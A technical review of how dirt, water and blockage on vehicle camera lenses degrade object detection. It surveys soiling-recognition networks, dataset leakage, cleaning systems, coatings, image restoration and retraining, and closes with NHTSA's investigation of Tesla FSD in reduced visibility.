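Training could also help. Every camera has different defects, and a manufacturer is unlikely to train a separate network for each car, but it could train one network on many artificial blemishes and give it a map of the individual camera's defects as an extra input. Augustine and colleagues deliberately trained only on clean images, so their results do not show how much of the harm such training would prevent.

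Without correction, a fixed defect can cause the same miss repeatedly, especially when the car is on a collision course. If a car and a pedestrian are heading for the same point in straight lines at constant speeds and will reach it together, the pedestrian stays at the same angle from the car and so at nearly the same place in the image. A blemish there keeps covering the pedestrian, while most of the scene moves past it.

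For example, a camera with a 50-degree horizontal field of view and an image 1,280 pixels wide might have a blemish that appears 20 pixels wide at the height of the horizon. A pedestrian 0.5 metres wide and 1.7 metres tall fills about 11 by 39 pixels at 60 metres. The blemish can cover nearly half of the pedestrian at that distance, but only 8 percent at 20 metres. It might therefore delay detection without preventing it, but at 50 km/h the car travels those 40 metres in less than three seconds. The same delay could recur whenever a pedestrian approached from that angle, even if the camera's average recall were almost normal.

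## Road images of soiled lenses and software that recognises soiling

A car can wash a lens, or stop relying on part of an image, only if its software detects the dirt. Engineers train this software mostly on images recorded by driving cars with soiled cameras. The dirt in these images is realistically out of focus and the light on it changes as the car moves, both of which are hard to reproduce with overlays and bench tests. However, a soiled camera doesn't also record a clean view of the same moment, so the images are much better for learning what dirt looks like than for measuring how many objects it hides.

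### Valeo's images and networks

Much of the published work comes from Valeo. In 2019, Uřičář and colleagues collected 76,448 images by taking every tenth frame from short videos, and had people roughly outline the opaque and transparent regions. They suggested that software that recognises soiling could be used to start a washer, lower confidence in the affected part of the image, or choose an image restoration method. Their washer sprayed warm water from a tank that has to be refilled, so false alarms waste water.

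Their network shared its early layers with an object detector to save computing power. One version classified each image as a whole by whether it contained opaque or transparent soiling. Bauer (2023), in *A Feature-based Approach for the Recognition of Image Quality Degradation*, calculated from the published counts that its accuracy was 99.93 percent. The accuracy was only 83.97 percent when the network was trained only on images from the front and rear cameras and the test included the side cameras.

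A second version classified each 64 by 64 pixel tile. It found about 99 percent of the soiled tiles, but its precision was only 59 to 71 percent, depending on the camera, so roughly a third of the tiles it flagged were not soiled. The paper also reports a true positive rate of 52 to 58 percent for image-level classification, which is hard to reconcile with the 99.93 percent figure unless "image-level" is the wrong label.

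Slightly more than half of the test images were soiled, far more than in ordinary driving. If a network detects 99 percent of soiled images and wrongly flags 1 percent of clean ones, half of its alarms will be false when one image in 100 is soiled. A driver could then often see a warning about a clean camera.

*WoodScape*, also from 2019, released 5,000 labelled soiling images from four fisheye cameras, each with a 190-degree view. A small network scored 84.5 percent at naming the types of soiling in each image.

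*SoildNet* (2019) shrank the software to fit a car processor that performs about a trillion operations per second. The network has 87,601 parameters and takes up 478 kilobytes, while ResNet-10, a small standard network, has 4.9 million parameters. It divides each image into 240 tiles of 64 by 64 pixels and labels each one clean, opaque or transparent, whichever covers most of the tile. The training data included many clean images to reduce false alarms, but the network still labelled 4.4 percent of clean tiles as soiled. If the errors are spread evenly, that is about 11 tiles per clean image, so a washer triggered by any single tile would run almost constantly.

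### Generating the missing twin

Valeo's researchers collected real soiling by putting dirt on a lens, having somebody drive for a while, and repeating this with a new pattern of dirt. *Let's Get Dirty* describes how they instead generated soiled images from clean ones, so that each soiled image had a clean version of the same image.

One project to add artificial dirt to clean road images began with CycleGAN, a network that learns to turn one kind of image into another without needing matched pairs. It added dirt but also altered the rest of the picture. A second network therefore located the dirt, and a program blurred its outline and copied only that region onto the clean original. This worked for opaque soiling but was poorly suited to water. A later version, DirtyGAN, first generates the outline of the dirt and then changes only the pixels inside it.

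The generated images improved training when added to real ones but could not replace them. A network trained on 8,000 real soiled images scored 74 percent on real test images, measured by the overlap between true and predicted soiled regions. Adding 8,000 generated images raised the score to 92 percent, while flipping the real images and changing their contrast instead left it below 80 percent. A network trained on generated images alone scored 47 percent.

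### From an outline to the washer

*TiledSoilingNet* estimates how much of each tile each class covers, whereas earlier systems identified the class that covers the largest share. Those systems started the washer when most tiles belonged to a soiled class. The paper gives the example of a tile that scores 47 percent for clean, 5 for transparent, 13 for semi-transparent and 35 for opaque. The earlier systems would count this tile as clean because clean has the highest score, although the three soiled classes add up to 53 percent.

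The newer method works as follows:

1. People outline the soiled regions in the training images and mark each one as transparent, semi-transparent or opaque.
2. A program divides the image into a grid of 4 by 4 tiles and calculates the share of each tile that each class covers. In an image of 1280 by 800 pixels, a tile has 64,000 pixels, so 22,400 opaque pixels give an opaque share of 0.35. The four shares, including clean, add up to 1.
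3. The network learns to predict these four shares for all 16 tiles directly from the image, without tracing the edges of the dirt.
4. The researchers measure its error by comparing the predicted shares with the true ones.

The error measure is the root mean square error (RMSE):

RMSE = √[(1/N) × Σ (true share − predicted share)²]

Here N is the number of tiles, and the sum runs over all tiles and classes. Suppose the true shares for one tile are 0.47 clean, 0.05 transparent, 0.13 semi-transparent and 0.35 opaque, and the network predicts 0.55, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.30. The squared differences add up to 0.0098, so the RMSE for that tile is about 0.10.

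On the test images, the RMSE for each class was between 0.095 and 0.107. An RMSE of 0.10 can mean that every tile is wrong by 10 percentage points, which hardly matters for controlling a lens washer, or that 99 tiles in 100 are exactly right and the last is completely wrong, which could leave a blind spot undetected. Publishing the largest errors as well as the RMSE would distinguish these cases.

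The paper doesn't specify how much of the lens should be soiled before the washer starts. A manufacturer could set a limit on the combined share of opaque and semi-transparent soiling, with a lower limit for tiles that show the road ahead. Until the lens is clean, the car could lower the scores of objects detected in soiled tiles, or require radar to confirm those objects, and use the other tiles normally. But Uřičář and colleagues warned that a neural network uses the whole image, so dirt in one tile may also affect detection in another.

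### Why water is harder to recognise than mud

Both tile-based networks recognised opaque soiling much better than transparent soiling. The table shows the share of tiles in each class that each network labelled correctly.

| Class | *SoildNet* | *TiledSoilingNet* |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96% | 91% |
| Transparent | 60% | 58% |
| Semi-transparent | Not used | 70% |
| Opaque | 93% | 89% |

Transparent soiling changes the image less than mud does, because much of the scene remains visible. Soiling also has no typical shape for a network to learn. Uřičář and colleagues found that their network often mistook motion blur at high speed for transparent soiling.

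*SoildNet*'s errors matter more than *TiledSoilingNet*'s because it often confused transparent tiles with clean ones, which would leave a wet lens unwashed. *TiledSoilingNet* called only about 1.5 percent of transparent tiles clean and mostly put the rest in other soiled classes, so a washer could still run. *TiledSoilingNet* also mistook clouds and sun glare for opaque soiling.

The share of transparent tiles that the network labelled correctly ranged from 24 percent for the camera on the left of the car to 79 percent for the one on the right. These two cameras have mirror-image views and should be about equally difficult, so the difference probably comes from the particular recordings. Overall, the network labelled 87 percent of tiles correctly, but software that labelled every tile "clean" would have scored 67 percent.

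### Dirt stays still while the scene moves

Comparing frames over time can reveal something a single image can't, which is that pixels behind a drop change less than they would through clean glass. Under the blending model, a drop that intercepts a share *a* of the light reduces the change to about (1 − *a*) times its clean-glass value, because the blurred light from the drop itself changes little from frame to frame. If the passing scene would change a pixel by 30 brightness levels through clean glass, a drop with an *a* of 0.8 reduces the change to about 6.

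*Adherent Raindrop Detection and Removal in Video* (You, Tan and colleagues, 2013) describes a method that adds up the changes in each part of the image over 100 frames, or about four seconds of video. It marks regions with unusually small totals as drops if they are also fairly round and not too large. In moderate wind, drops stayed in place for minutes, long enough for the method to work. An earlier method for vehicle cameras, described in *Self-detection of optical contamination or occlusion in vehicle vision systems* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2008), also looks for static regions, then checks each one for blurred edges.

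Thin soiling remains difficult to detect. With an *a* of 0.1, the pixel in the example still changes by 27 levels instead of 30, and ordinary variation in the scene can easily hide that difference. On a straight road, distant objects cause false detections because they barely move in the image, like dirt. Most of the scene also stays still when the car is stationary.

Soboleva and Shipitko (2021), in *Raindrops on Windshield*, looked for regions without sharp edges across a series of frames, to avoid mistaking distant objects for drops. They measured the brightness differences between neighbouring pixels, averaged them over the series and marked areas where the average was low. They scored the method by the chance that a series with drops gets a higher rating than one without, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. It scored 0.83 for series of ten frames. When the vehicle was turning, so that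 distant objects moved across the image, it scored 0.92, compared with 0.87 for an older method that looks for unchanging pixels. The test in turns used only 20 series, so this difference is uncertain.

Soboleva and Shipitko's software reports drops when they cover more than 10 percent of the image. They chose this limit because they judged that blocking a tenth of the image could make driving unsafe, but they did not test it with an object detector. Son and colleagues proposed the same limit for cleaning, based on their bench test, but Soboleva and Shipitko's choice is not independent evidence for it.

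### Repeated scenes and faulty labels

High accuracies on the public soiling images are hard to trust. Beránek, Diviš and Gruber (2025) found in *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* that the 5,000 images usually come in runs of seven or eight consecutive frames, and that the original division into training and test images splits these runs. A network can therefore be tested on a frame almost identical to one it was trained on, with the same splash in the same place. This data leakage lets a network score well by memorising a splash instead of learning to recognise dirt.

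Valeo's larger collection may have a similar problem. In *TiledSoilingNet*, flipping images and varying their colours lowered the validation scores, although this normally helps a network to cope with new scenes. The researchers suspected that their scenes were so alike that memorising them improved the scores.

Beránek and colleagues also checked the labels by hand. They found 685 images with plainly wrong labels, such as outlines cut off partway, and 519 with unclear ones. About 1,375 images had labels that didn't distinguish consistently between transparent and semi-transparent. If these groups don't overlap, they make up about half of the public images.

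Beránek and colleagues made a new division of the images that keeps each run of frames together, and trained nine networks to label every pixel. The best network labelled 94.0 percent of pixels correctly, and a larger version of it reached 94.5 percent. They compare this with 87.4 percent for *TiledSoilingNet*, but the comparison doesn't establish that labelling pixels is better, because that network was tested on different images and labelled whole tiles, 16 to an image. They also mistook these for tiles of 4 by 4 pixels. Their own test images kept the original labels, including the errors. They did not test the same network on both the old and the new division, which would have shown how much the leakage inflates accuracy.

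Similar caution applies to Bauer's results. Bauer used only 20 hand-designed measures of brightness, contrast and blur, and recognised soiled images with an accuracy of 95.5 to 99.8 percent on four datasets. After training on front and rear cameras only, the method reached 91.8 percent when tested on all four cameras, compared with 84.0 percent for Valeo's network, though on a smaller set of images. In the public Valeo data, however, the 8,234 clean images appear to come from a different part of the collection than the 5,000 soiled ones, so the software may have learned to recognise differences between the recordings as well as dirt.

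### Does measured dirt predict missed objects?

A map of the dirt on a lens, however accurate, is useful for safety only if it helps predict what the detector will miss. Valeo's soiling images can't be used to test this because they have no labels for cars or pedestrians. *Let's Get Dirty* instead measured how much generated soiling reduced the accuracy of a semantic segmentation network. The network's mean IoU fell from 56.6 percent on clean images to 34.8 percent on soiled ones. On street images from the Cityscapes dataset, it fell from 38.1 to 26.6 percent. The published scores are not broken down by soiling coverage, so it is unclear whether more dirt led to a larger drop.

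*VALISENS* (Wan, Keen and colleagues, 2025) measured object detection on the road with a real camera. Mean average precision was 0.65 with a clear lens, 0.54 with a broken one and 0.28 with leaves over the lens. Its separate software for recognising the camera's condition was reliable, with an F1 of 0.981, but a label such as "blocked" doesn't show whether detection has fallen slightly or by more than half.

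Much of the difficulty comes from where the soiling sits in the image. Guo and Song (2026), in *Hidden Hazards*, tested three models that plan a path directly from camera images. They took 691 street scenes with a road user in the car's path and drew a dark, blurred disc either over the road user or at the same height on the far side of the image, keeping its size and darkness the same.

The disc changed the planned path when it covered the road user, but not when it was elsewhere in the image. Two of the three models kept their speed or accelerated when they could no longer detect the hazard, and one of these, AutoVLA, had more collisions. The third slowed down. Software that reports only how much of the image is covered would give the same reading for both positions. These results come from planning models tested with simulated dirt, but position matters for detectors too.

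### Estimating reliability directly

In *Research on a Detection Algorithm of Contaminant on Automotive Cameras Optical Surface*, Ran, Hu and colleagues (2024) adapted YOLOv8 to draw boxes around contaminants as if they were road objects. The adapted model reached an mAP50 of 95.7 percent at 110 frames per second on a mixture of photographed and composite images. Its mAP50–95 was only 66.9 percent, which means that many boxes fitted the dirt loosely. Such boxes are accurate enough for starting a washer, but less useful for deciding which pedestrians the dirt might hide.

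Other researchers try to warn of unreliable detection before it happens. Aher (2026), in *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis*, trained a network to estimate the severity of twelve problems, including fog, blur and lens blockage, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A formula combines them into a health index:

health = (1 − s₁)^k₁ × (1 − s₂)^k₂ × …

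Here *s* is the severity of each problem and *k* is a weight that Aher chose. Lens blockage has the highest weight, 1.84. If blockage is the only problem and its severity is 0.3, the index is 0.7^1.84, or 0.52, which counts as critical. Compression has a weight of 0.76, so the same severity gives an index of 0.7^0.76, or 0.76, which counts only as degraded.

On altered KITTI images, the index fell below its warning level of 0.8 before YOLOv8 failed. The average gap between the two was 0.47 on the severity scale. With an alarm almost half the scale before failure, the car may wash its lens or restrict its functions while the detector is still working well. Because the gap is measured in severity, it doesn't show how many seconds a driver would have.

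For lens blockage, the problem with the highest weight in the index, the index's correlation with YOLOv8's performance was only 0.25, because mAP fell only when the blockage overlapped a labelled object. Aher's network also produces a map of unreliable regions, and software can average the map's values inside each detected box to rate that detection. This accounts for the position of the unreliable regions, but it gives no rating for a pedestrian the detector has missed, because there is no box.

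Another approach monitors the detector's internal features. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) describes training these features to group images by how they are degraded instead of by what they show. An image's distance from the group of normal images then serves as a warning of degradation. This warning doesn't depend on the object scores, which can stay high on a degraded image. It applies to the whole image, so it can't show whether dirt blocks the view of the road or the sky.

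*TRIM* (2026) predicts a lidar detector's misses directly by tracking the detector's internal signals over several frames. A camera version for soiling would need training on soiled images with the hidden objects labelled. Engineers could record these by mounting a clean camera beside the soiled one and using the clean images to label both sets, much as Eberhardt et al. paired a wet lens with a dry one.

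## Trials of cleaning, coatings, image restoration and retraining

When a lens gets dirty, a car can clean it or try to detect objects in spite of the dirt. A fair test of any remedy needs three scores from the same detector: one with a clean lens, one with a soiled lens, and one with the remedy applied to the soiled lens. The share of the lost detection that the remedy recovers is then

recovery = (score with remedy − soiled score) / (clean score − soiled score)

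Recovery is the share of the lost detection score that a remedy restores. If soiling lowers mAP from 0.70 to 0.40 and a remedy raises it to 0.55, recovery is 50 percent. Recovery is negative if the remedy makes detection worse. Few trials report all three scores (clean, soiled and after the remedy), and trials of cleaning and coatings usually measure dirt removal or image quality instead of detection.

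### How cleaning systems work

A washer sends a jet of water across the curved surface of the lens. Continental (2017), which sells such systems, says that antifreeze in the tank or a heated supply line can stop the water freezing on the lens. Uřičář and colleagues mention that some systems also have an air blower to clear the remaining water.

*Experimental Analysis of Various Blockage Performance for LiDAR Sensor Cleaning Evaluation* (2023) describes two other methods, which use electricity and need no washer fluid. In the first, an alternating voltage makes a piezoelectric element vibrate, which shakes drops off the surface. The second, electrowetting, uses a voltage to change a drop's shape so that it comes off. Electrowetting needs little equipment, but damage to the exposed wiring makes it less durable.

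According to Viodi's *The Automatic Camera Cleaner for Clear Autonomous Driving* (2026), an industry blog, Maxell's ultrasonic lens unit vibrates to turn raindrops into a fine mist as soon as they land. In winter it switches to a different frequency, which warms the lens and melts snow and ice. The blog gives no detection scores to support these product claims.

Electric fields can also remove solid dirt by moving water drops across a surface. In *Continuous Droplet-Actuating Platforms via an Electric Field Gradient*, researchers applied 100 volts to move a drop of rainwater across a lubricated surface, where it picked up sand and dirt particles between 10 and 1,000 micrometres wide. *Self-Cleaning*, a review of such surfaces, describes an experiment in which moving drops removed more than 90 percent of the particles in their path, a figure that excludes dirt beside the path. The apparatus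 had a second plate 0.3 mm above the surface, which would be hard to fit in front of a camera.

Heating works best on small amounts of water. *Deep Learning-Based Multiple Droplet Contamination Detector for Vision Systems* describes a transparent heater paired with software that finds the drops. Evaporating a gram of water takes about 2,400 joules, so a heater that delivers 5 watts to the water needs at least 2.4 seconds to dry a 5-microlitre drop and at least 48 seconds to dry 0.1 millilitres. Evaporation also leaves behind any dirt in the water.

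### A small residue can undo most of the cleaning

Detection depends more on the contamination that remains after cleaning than on the share removed, which is what laboratories often report. Suppose a cleaning system removes 95 percent of 0.1 millilitres of water on a bare cover glass, leaving 5 microlitres. If the remaining water forms a single drop at the centre, detection may be no better than before cleaning, because Kim and colleagues measured an mAP of 0 with one central drop of more than 3 microlitres. The same amount in 50 tiny drops would cover only about 4 percent of the 30 mm disc on which they measured coverage.

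In *Sensor and camera cleaning system for cars*, Valeo, which sells such systems, advertises "perfect video 100% of the time, instead of 55%" without cleaning. Even if accurate, these percentages can't be converted into recovered detections. A more useful trial would test a detector on the same scene through clean, soiled and freshly washed glass. It would also record how long the wash took, because a car at 100 km/h travels 28 metres in each second that a jet covers the lens.

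ISO 24650 already provides a common procedure for testing how well cleaning systems work on the sensors of automated vehicles, and Fraunhofer IVV offers test rigs that comply with it (*Sensor Cleaning Systems*). Adding an object detector to such a rig would provide the missing detection score.

### Coatings keep images sharper, but they wear

In *UV-durable self-cleaning coatings for autonomous driving*, Lu, Zhao and Hellerman (2024) tested a water-repelling coating made by PPG Industries, where all three work. They photographed a checkerboard through glass or polycarbonate windows while applying artificial rain, mud, fog and insects.

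For the clearest comparison, researchers coated only the left half of a window and sprayed the whole window with heavy rain for about six seconds. The drops averaged 1.8 mm across and moved horizontally at about 41 km/h. Before the rain, MTF50 was 0.26 on both sides.

| | Coated half | Uncoated half |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of MTF50 during rain | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Loss of MTF50 after rain stopped | 0.01 | 0.12 |

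The uncoated half lost about 80 percent of its sharpness, compared with 15 percent for the coated half. The coating also helped after the rain, when water left on the uncoated half still blurred the checkerboard.

Fog was harder to repel. After ten minutes, drops covered 54 percent of the coated glass and 67 percent of the uncoated glass. Lu and colleagues found that the contact angle predicted the loss of sharpness well in light and heavy rain but poorly in fog, possibly because they had not controlled the laboratory's humidity.

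The difference was larger with mud. Lu and colleagues sprayed windows with a light mixture of dust, salt and water, let them dry and measured haze, the share of light that the window scatters. They repeated the test on windows that had been exposed to cycles of strong light, heat and moisture in a weathering machine.

| Hours of weathering | Haze on coated glass | Haze on uncoated glass |
|---|---|---|
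| 0 | 0% | 1.1% |
| 500 | 0% | 8.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.07% | 19.9% |

Weathering had made the uncoated glass attract water more strongly, lowering the contact angle of water on it from 58 to 5 degrees. Muddy water then spread into a film and left more dirt when it dried. Water-attracting coatings may have the same problem, so one that performs well in clean rain may perform badly on a muddy road.

Lu and colleagues also fired a cricket at each window at 45 mph. A blast of air removed nearly all the dried remains from the coated glass but left a blurred patch on the uncoated glass. This comparison is weaker than the one with rain because the crickets landed in slightly different places, which affected one of the two image-quality measures.

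The coating lasted longer on polycarbonate with a hard surface layer than on glass. On the polycarbonate, the contact angle was still above 100 degrees after 3,000 hours in the weathering machine. On glass, it was below 90 degrees after 2,000 hours and below 50 degrees after 2,500, when the coating was almost completely gone. Lu and colleagues linked the decline to a loss of fluorine, which gives the coating its low surface energy.

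These hours can't be converted directly into years on a car. The weathering cycles also left out wiping, brushing and high-pressure washing, which could wear the coating away sooner. Peczonczyk, Misovski and colleagues (2022), in *Fouling and Cleaning of Transparent, Functional Coatings for Autonomous Vehicle Sensors*, developed a test stand that imitates use more closely. It repeatedly soils and cleans camera covers, before and after artificial weathering, and measures the effect on the image.

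Lu and colleagues did not run an object detector, so their results do not show how much detection accuracy recovered. MTF50, a measure of image sharpness, can be a poor predictor of that accuracy. Kim and colleagues' comparison of a water-repelling coating with bare glass is more direct evidence that such a coating helps detection.

### How software removes dirt from an image

A restoration network learns from pairs of images, one clean and one degraded. It predicts the clean image from the degraded one, and training adjusts the network to reduce the difference between its prediction and the real clean image.

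DeRaindrop, a network from 2018, first maps the drops in an image and then repaints those areas, while a second network checks whether the result looks like a real clean photograph. SR3 is a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into a clean image in many small steps, guided by the degraded image. *Video Waterdrop Removal via Spatio-Temporal Fusion in Driving Scenes* (Wen, Wu and Chen, 2023) describes a network that combines several video frames to fill in the parts of the scene hidden by drops on the windscreen.

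Restoration can work well on transparent soiling because some light from the scene still reaches each pixel. Where opaque mud blocks all the light, *a* in the blending model is 1 and the pixel shows only the colour of the mud. An empty road and a road with a pedestrian hidden behind the mud then produce the same image, so no calculation on that image can tell them apart. A network trained to produce realistic pictures will usually fill the blocked area with the most likely content, which is empty road.

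Earlier frames can supply real information about a hidden area if the scene has moved past the dirt. But a pedestrian on a collision course stays in nearly the same place in the image, so the dirt may hide them in every frame. Another camera can help in that case. *I Can See Clearly Now* (2019) describes older methods that find drops by comparing two views and replace the affected area with the matching part of the other image.

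### When a cleaner image does not improve detection

Hnewa and Radha (2020), in *Object Detection Under Rainy Conditions for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied three rain-removal networks to real road images from BDD100K that contain both falling rain and drops on the windscreen. They then ran two detectors they had trained on clear-weather images. The table gives mAP in percent.

| Images and remedy | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv3 |
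|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 44.5 | 52.6 |
| Rain, no remedy | 39.0 | 49.4 |
| Rain, restored by DDN | 37.8 | 47.9 |
| Rain, restored by DeRaindrop | 36.3 | 46.7 |
| Rain, restored by PReNet | 34.3 | 44.4 |

All three networks made detection worse. DeRaindrop, the only one designed for drops on glass, had a recovery of about −50 percent with Faster R-CNN and −85 percent with YOLOv3. These percentages are approximate because the clear and rainy images show different streets. The loss caused by restoration is more certain because it was measured on the same rainy images before and after processing. Hnewa and Radha attribute this loss to smoothing, which removed edges that the detectors relied on. The networks were also trained mainly on synthetic rain, often over still scenes.

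Newer results are better on average. In *TaskGuard* (Pham, 2026), a more recent restoration network, Restormer, raised AP from 0.358 to 0.382 on 198 photographs of real rain. There was no clear-weather score for the same scenes, so it is unknown how much of the accuracy lost to rain was recovered. Pham also degraded 200 ordinary photographs with noise, motion blur, defocus or synthetic rain, each at three levels, and restored every version. In 18.1 percent of the 2,400 cases, restoration lowered the image's F1 or increased the number of missed objects. In one case, the detector YOLO11s correctly identified a cow before restoration but labelled it a horse, with higher confidence, afterwards.

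TaskGuard is designed to predict which restorations will help the detector. For each part of the image, it multiplies the change in the pixels after restoration by an estimate of how sensitive the detector's error is to those pixels. It combines the results with other measurements, such as changes in object scores, and keeps the original image if the predicted benefit is too small. For the three types of degradation not used in its training, TaskGuard reduced the share of harmful restorations from 18.3 to 11.6 percent, while AP fell slightly, from 0.513 to 0.507.

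On the real rain photographs, TaskGuard accepted only 8 of the 198 restored images but kept 78 percent of the improvement in AP, so restoring every frame may be unnecessary. However, TaskGuard estimates the detector's error by treating the objects found in the restored image as correct. If restoration painted over a pedestrian behind mud, the estimate would omit the pedestrian too. Pham did not test the method on lens dirt.

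Image-quality scores are not a reliable way to choose a restoration network. The method in *RainDancer* (2026) had the best image scores in its comparison but only the second-best detection, though it greatly improved detection compared with the rainy video. In *UAV-Rain1k* (2024), which uses aerial images with synthetic raindrops, all the methods tested improved YOLOv8's detections to some degree, but some removed parts of the scene along with the drops.

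Luo and colleagues reported one of the larger gains for drops on glass. Removing synthetic drops with SR3 raised the mAP of their own detector, YOLO-RA, from 0.68 to 0.76. But they used YOLOv7's detections on the clean images as the ground truth, so objects that YOLOv7 missed in clear weather did not count. Elsewhere in the paper, they reported an mAP of 0.85 for YOLO-RA on images with drops, which is higher than the score after restoration.

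The reported processing times are also doubtful. Adding SR3 raised the total from 8.5 to 10.6 milliseconds per image, but 1.8 of the extra 2.1 milliseconds came from removing duplicate boxes. SR3 is a diffusion model, which normally needs many passes through a large network, so the total probably leaves out most of the time spent on restoration.

Trials with real soiling have produced smaller gains, and for different tasks. *Desoiling Dataset* (Uřičář, Uličný and colleagues, 2019), mostly by Valeo engineers, contains more than 40 one-minute videos with clean and soiled versions of the same scene. According to *Surround-view Fisheye Camera Perception for Automated Driving* (2022), the team mounted three soiled cameras close to a clean one. Restoring the soiled images with CycleGAN improved road detection by 5 percent and the detection of lanes and kerbs by 3 percent. Roads and lanes are large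 and predictable, so a network can often fill in a missing piece correctly, but it can't infer in the same way whether mud is hiding a cyclist.

### Training detectors on soiled images

Retraining uses soiled images labelled with the correct boxes, so the detector learns to recognise objects from their visible parts and to ignore the edges of drops. Unlike restoration, it adds no processing time if the network stays the same size. Baris and colleagues improved performance by up to 35 percent this way, although heavy obstruction still caused severe losses.

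The benefit of retraining depends on how closely the training images match the real problem. Hnewa and Radha used an image-generating network to turn clear BDD100K images into rainy ones and trained their detectors on the results. On images of real rain, mAP rose by less than 0.1 points for both detectors. Individual classes changed more for YOLOv3, with AP rising by 2.1 points for pedestrians and falling by 1.9 for traffic signs.

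They also tried domain adaptation, which trains the detector to extract similar features from clear and rainy images and needs no labels for the rainy ones. This raised Faster R-CNN's mAP by 0.24 points, or about 4 percent of the mAP lost to rain. Detection of pedestrians again improved, but detection of traffic lights got worse.

Results from Luo and colleagues suggest that training on one kind of drop may not help with another. They trained YOLOv7 on images covered in many tiny drops, then counted the objects it detected in images with other kinds of drop. The table compares the number of cars detected with the number YOLOv7 detected in clean images.

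| Drops in the test images | Without training on drops | After training on tiny drops |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny drops | 25% fewer cars | 7% fewer |
| Tiny drops, four times as dense | Not reported | 21% fewer |
| Larger, rounded drops | 11% fewer cars | 15% fewer |

Training reduced the loss for tiny drops by more than two-thirds but did not help with larger ones. The two columns may come from different sets of images, and the counts can include false detections. After training, YOLOv7 reported 89 traffic lights behind tiny drops but 130 when the drops were four times as dense, which is hard to explain unless some detections were false. The comparison therefore suggests only that the gains from training may not transfer, and a better test would match each detection box to a real object.

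Eberhardt et al. found that training YOLOv7 on more realistic synthetic drops made it more robust, particularly when large drops blocked the lens.

In *Structuring a Training Strategy to Robustify Perception Models with Realistic Image Augmentations* (2024), training on degraded images did not make a detector worse on clear ones, which could happen because it has to handle both. The detector trained with altered copies of 2,000 images had the best results on both clear images and 1,000 images of real rain. However, the altered copies also gave it more training images, which may explain part of the improvement. Because the test used rain, it does not establish that training on synthetic rain or drops would prepare a detector for mud.

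### Other sensors and overlapping cameras

When mud completely hides a pedestrian from a camera, no amount of training can help the detector find them, but another sensor with a clear view of the same place can. In the tests by Kumar and colleagues, BEVFusion scored far higher with soiled cameras and a clean lidar than with clean cameras alone. The recovery formula gives more than 100 percent in this case because lidar adds information that even clean cameras lack. Lidar can't fully replace cameras, though, because it can locate a traffic light but can't normally show whether it is red.

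A second camera is less dependable if the software needs both views to estimate distance. In Ceccarelli and Secci's stereo tests, rain on one view lowered the score for three-dimensional boxes even though the other view was clean. Software that recognises the soiling could switch to the clean camera alone, but it could then no longer compare the two views.

One camera can compensate for another only where their views overlap. Four fisheye cameras with 190-degree views cover 760 degrees in total, so on average about two cameras see each direction around the car. Six cameras with 70-degree views cover only 420 degrees, so at most 60 of the 360 degrees have a second view. Even with the fisheye cameras, the second view may show an object near the edge of the image, where it is smaller and more distorted.

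Averaging recall over all cameras can also hide the loss of detection in one direction. If six cameras each face the same number of objects with a recall of 0.60, blocking one completely lowers the overall recall only to 0.50, even though the car no longer detects anything in that camera's sector. Tests of redundancy should therefore report recall separately for the blocked sector. They should also soil neighbouring sensors together, because spray that covers one camera often reaches the next.

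## Safety investigations, warnings and rules for blocked cameras

Crash records are poor evidence about dirt on cameras. A crash report may give the weather, light and speed, but it can describe the state of the camera's glass only if someone inspected it before rain or a wash changed it. The closest official investigation is about reduced camera visibility from glare, fog or airborne dust.

### The investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving

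Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, brakes and follows a route using only cameras, but the driver must supervise it. In October 2024, the US road safety agency NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of FSD after companies reported four crashes under its Standing General Order, which requires them to report crashes involving such systems. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) describes how each car had entered an area of poor visibility with FSD switched on. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian.

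NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026. The agency's opening summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), lists about 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, which matches later press reports.

| | October 2024 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles covered (estimate) | 2,410,002 | 3,203,754 |
| Crashes | 4 | 9 |
| People killed | 1 | 1 |
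| People injured | 1 | 1 |
| Alleged problem | FSD does not react properly to poor visibility | FSD does not recognise that its view is degraded and warn the driver properly |

NHTSA also planned to analyse six more recent incidents that may be related. An engineering analysis is the last stage before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall (Electrek, 2026), so opening one does not mean the agency has found the cars defective.

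The change in the last row of the table matters most for blocked cameras. NHTSA first investigated how FSD handles poor visibility and now concentrates on the software that should detect it. Tesla introduced this "degradation detection system" in mid-2021, when it began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the software either failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or warned the driver only just before impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

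One second's warning has little value at 100 km/h. The car covers 28 metres in that time, but it needs nearly 50 metres to stop, even if the driver reacts instantly and brakes hard on a dry road.

The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla submitted its report to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the detection software the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. In March 2026 NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

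The crash rate of FSD in poor visibility can't be calculated from nine crashes among 3.2 million vehicles, because many of those cars may seldom use FSD in fog or low sun. The count may also be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from uniformly identifying crashes with FSD engaged, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting for part of the period. NHTSA has since requested monthly mileage for each driving mode from July 2024 onwards. With those figures, it could calculate crashes per mile driven with FSD, but not per mile driven in poor visibility.

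### Why these crashes are weak evidence about dirt

Cleaning a windscreen does not remove fog or airborne dust. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla in July 2026, defines reduced visibility as circumstances "that the vehicle cannot clear", such as airborne matter or light sources. A footnote gives general rain as an example of something that wipers may clear.

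Mud that the wipers can remove therefore falls outside the definition. The wording might include a film on the inside of the windscreen, because the car cannot clear it, but all of NHTSA's examples are conditions outside the car. The letter mentions camera cleaning only once, in a request for details of a December 2024 update that, according to Tesla's release notes, improved how FSD handles blocked cameras.

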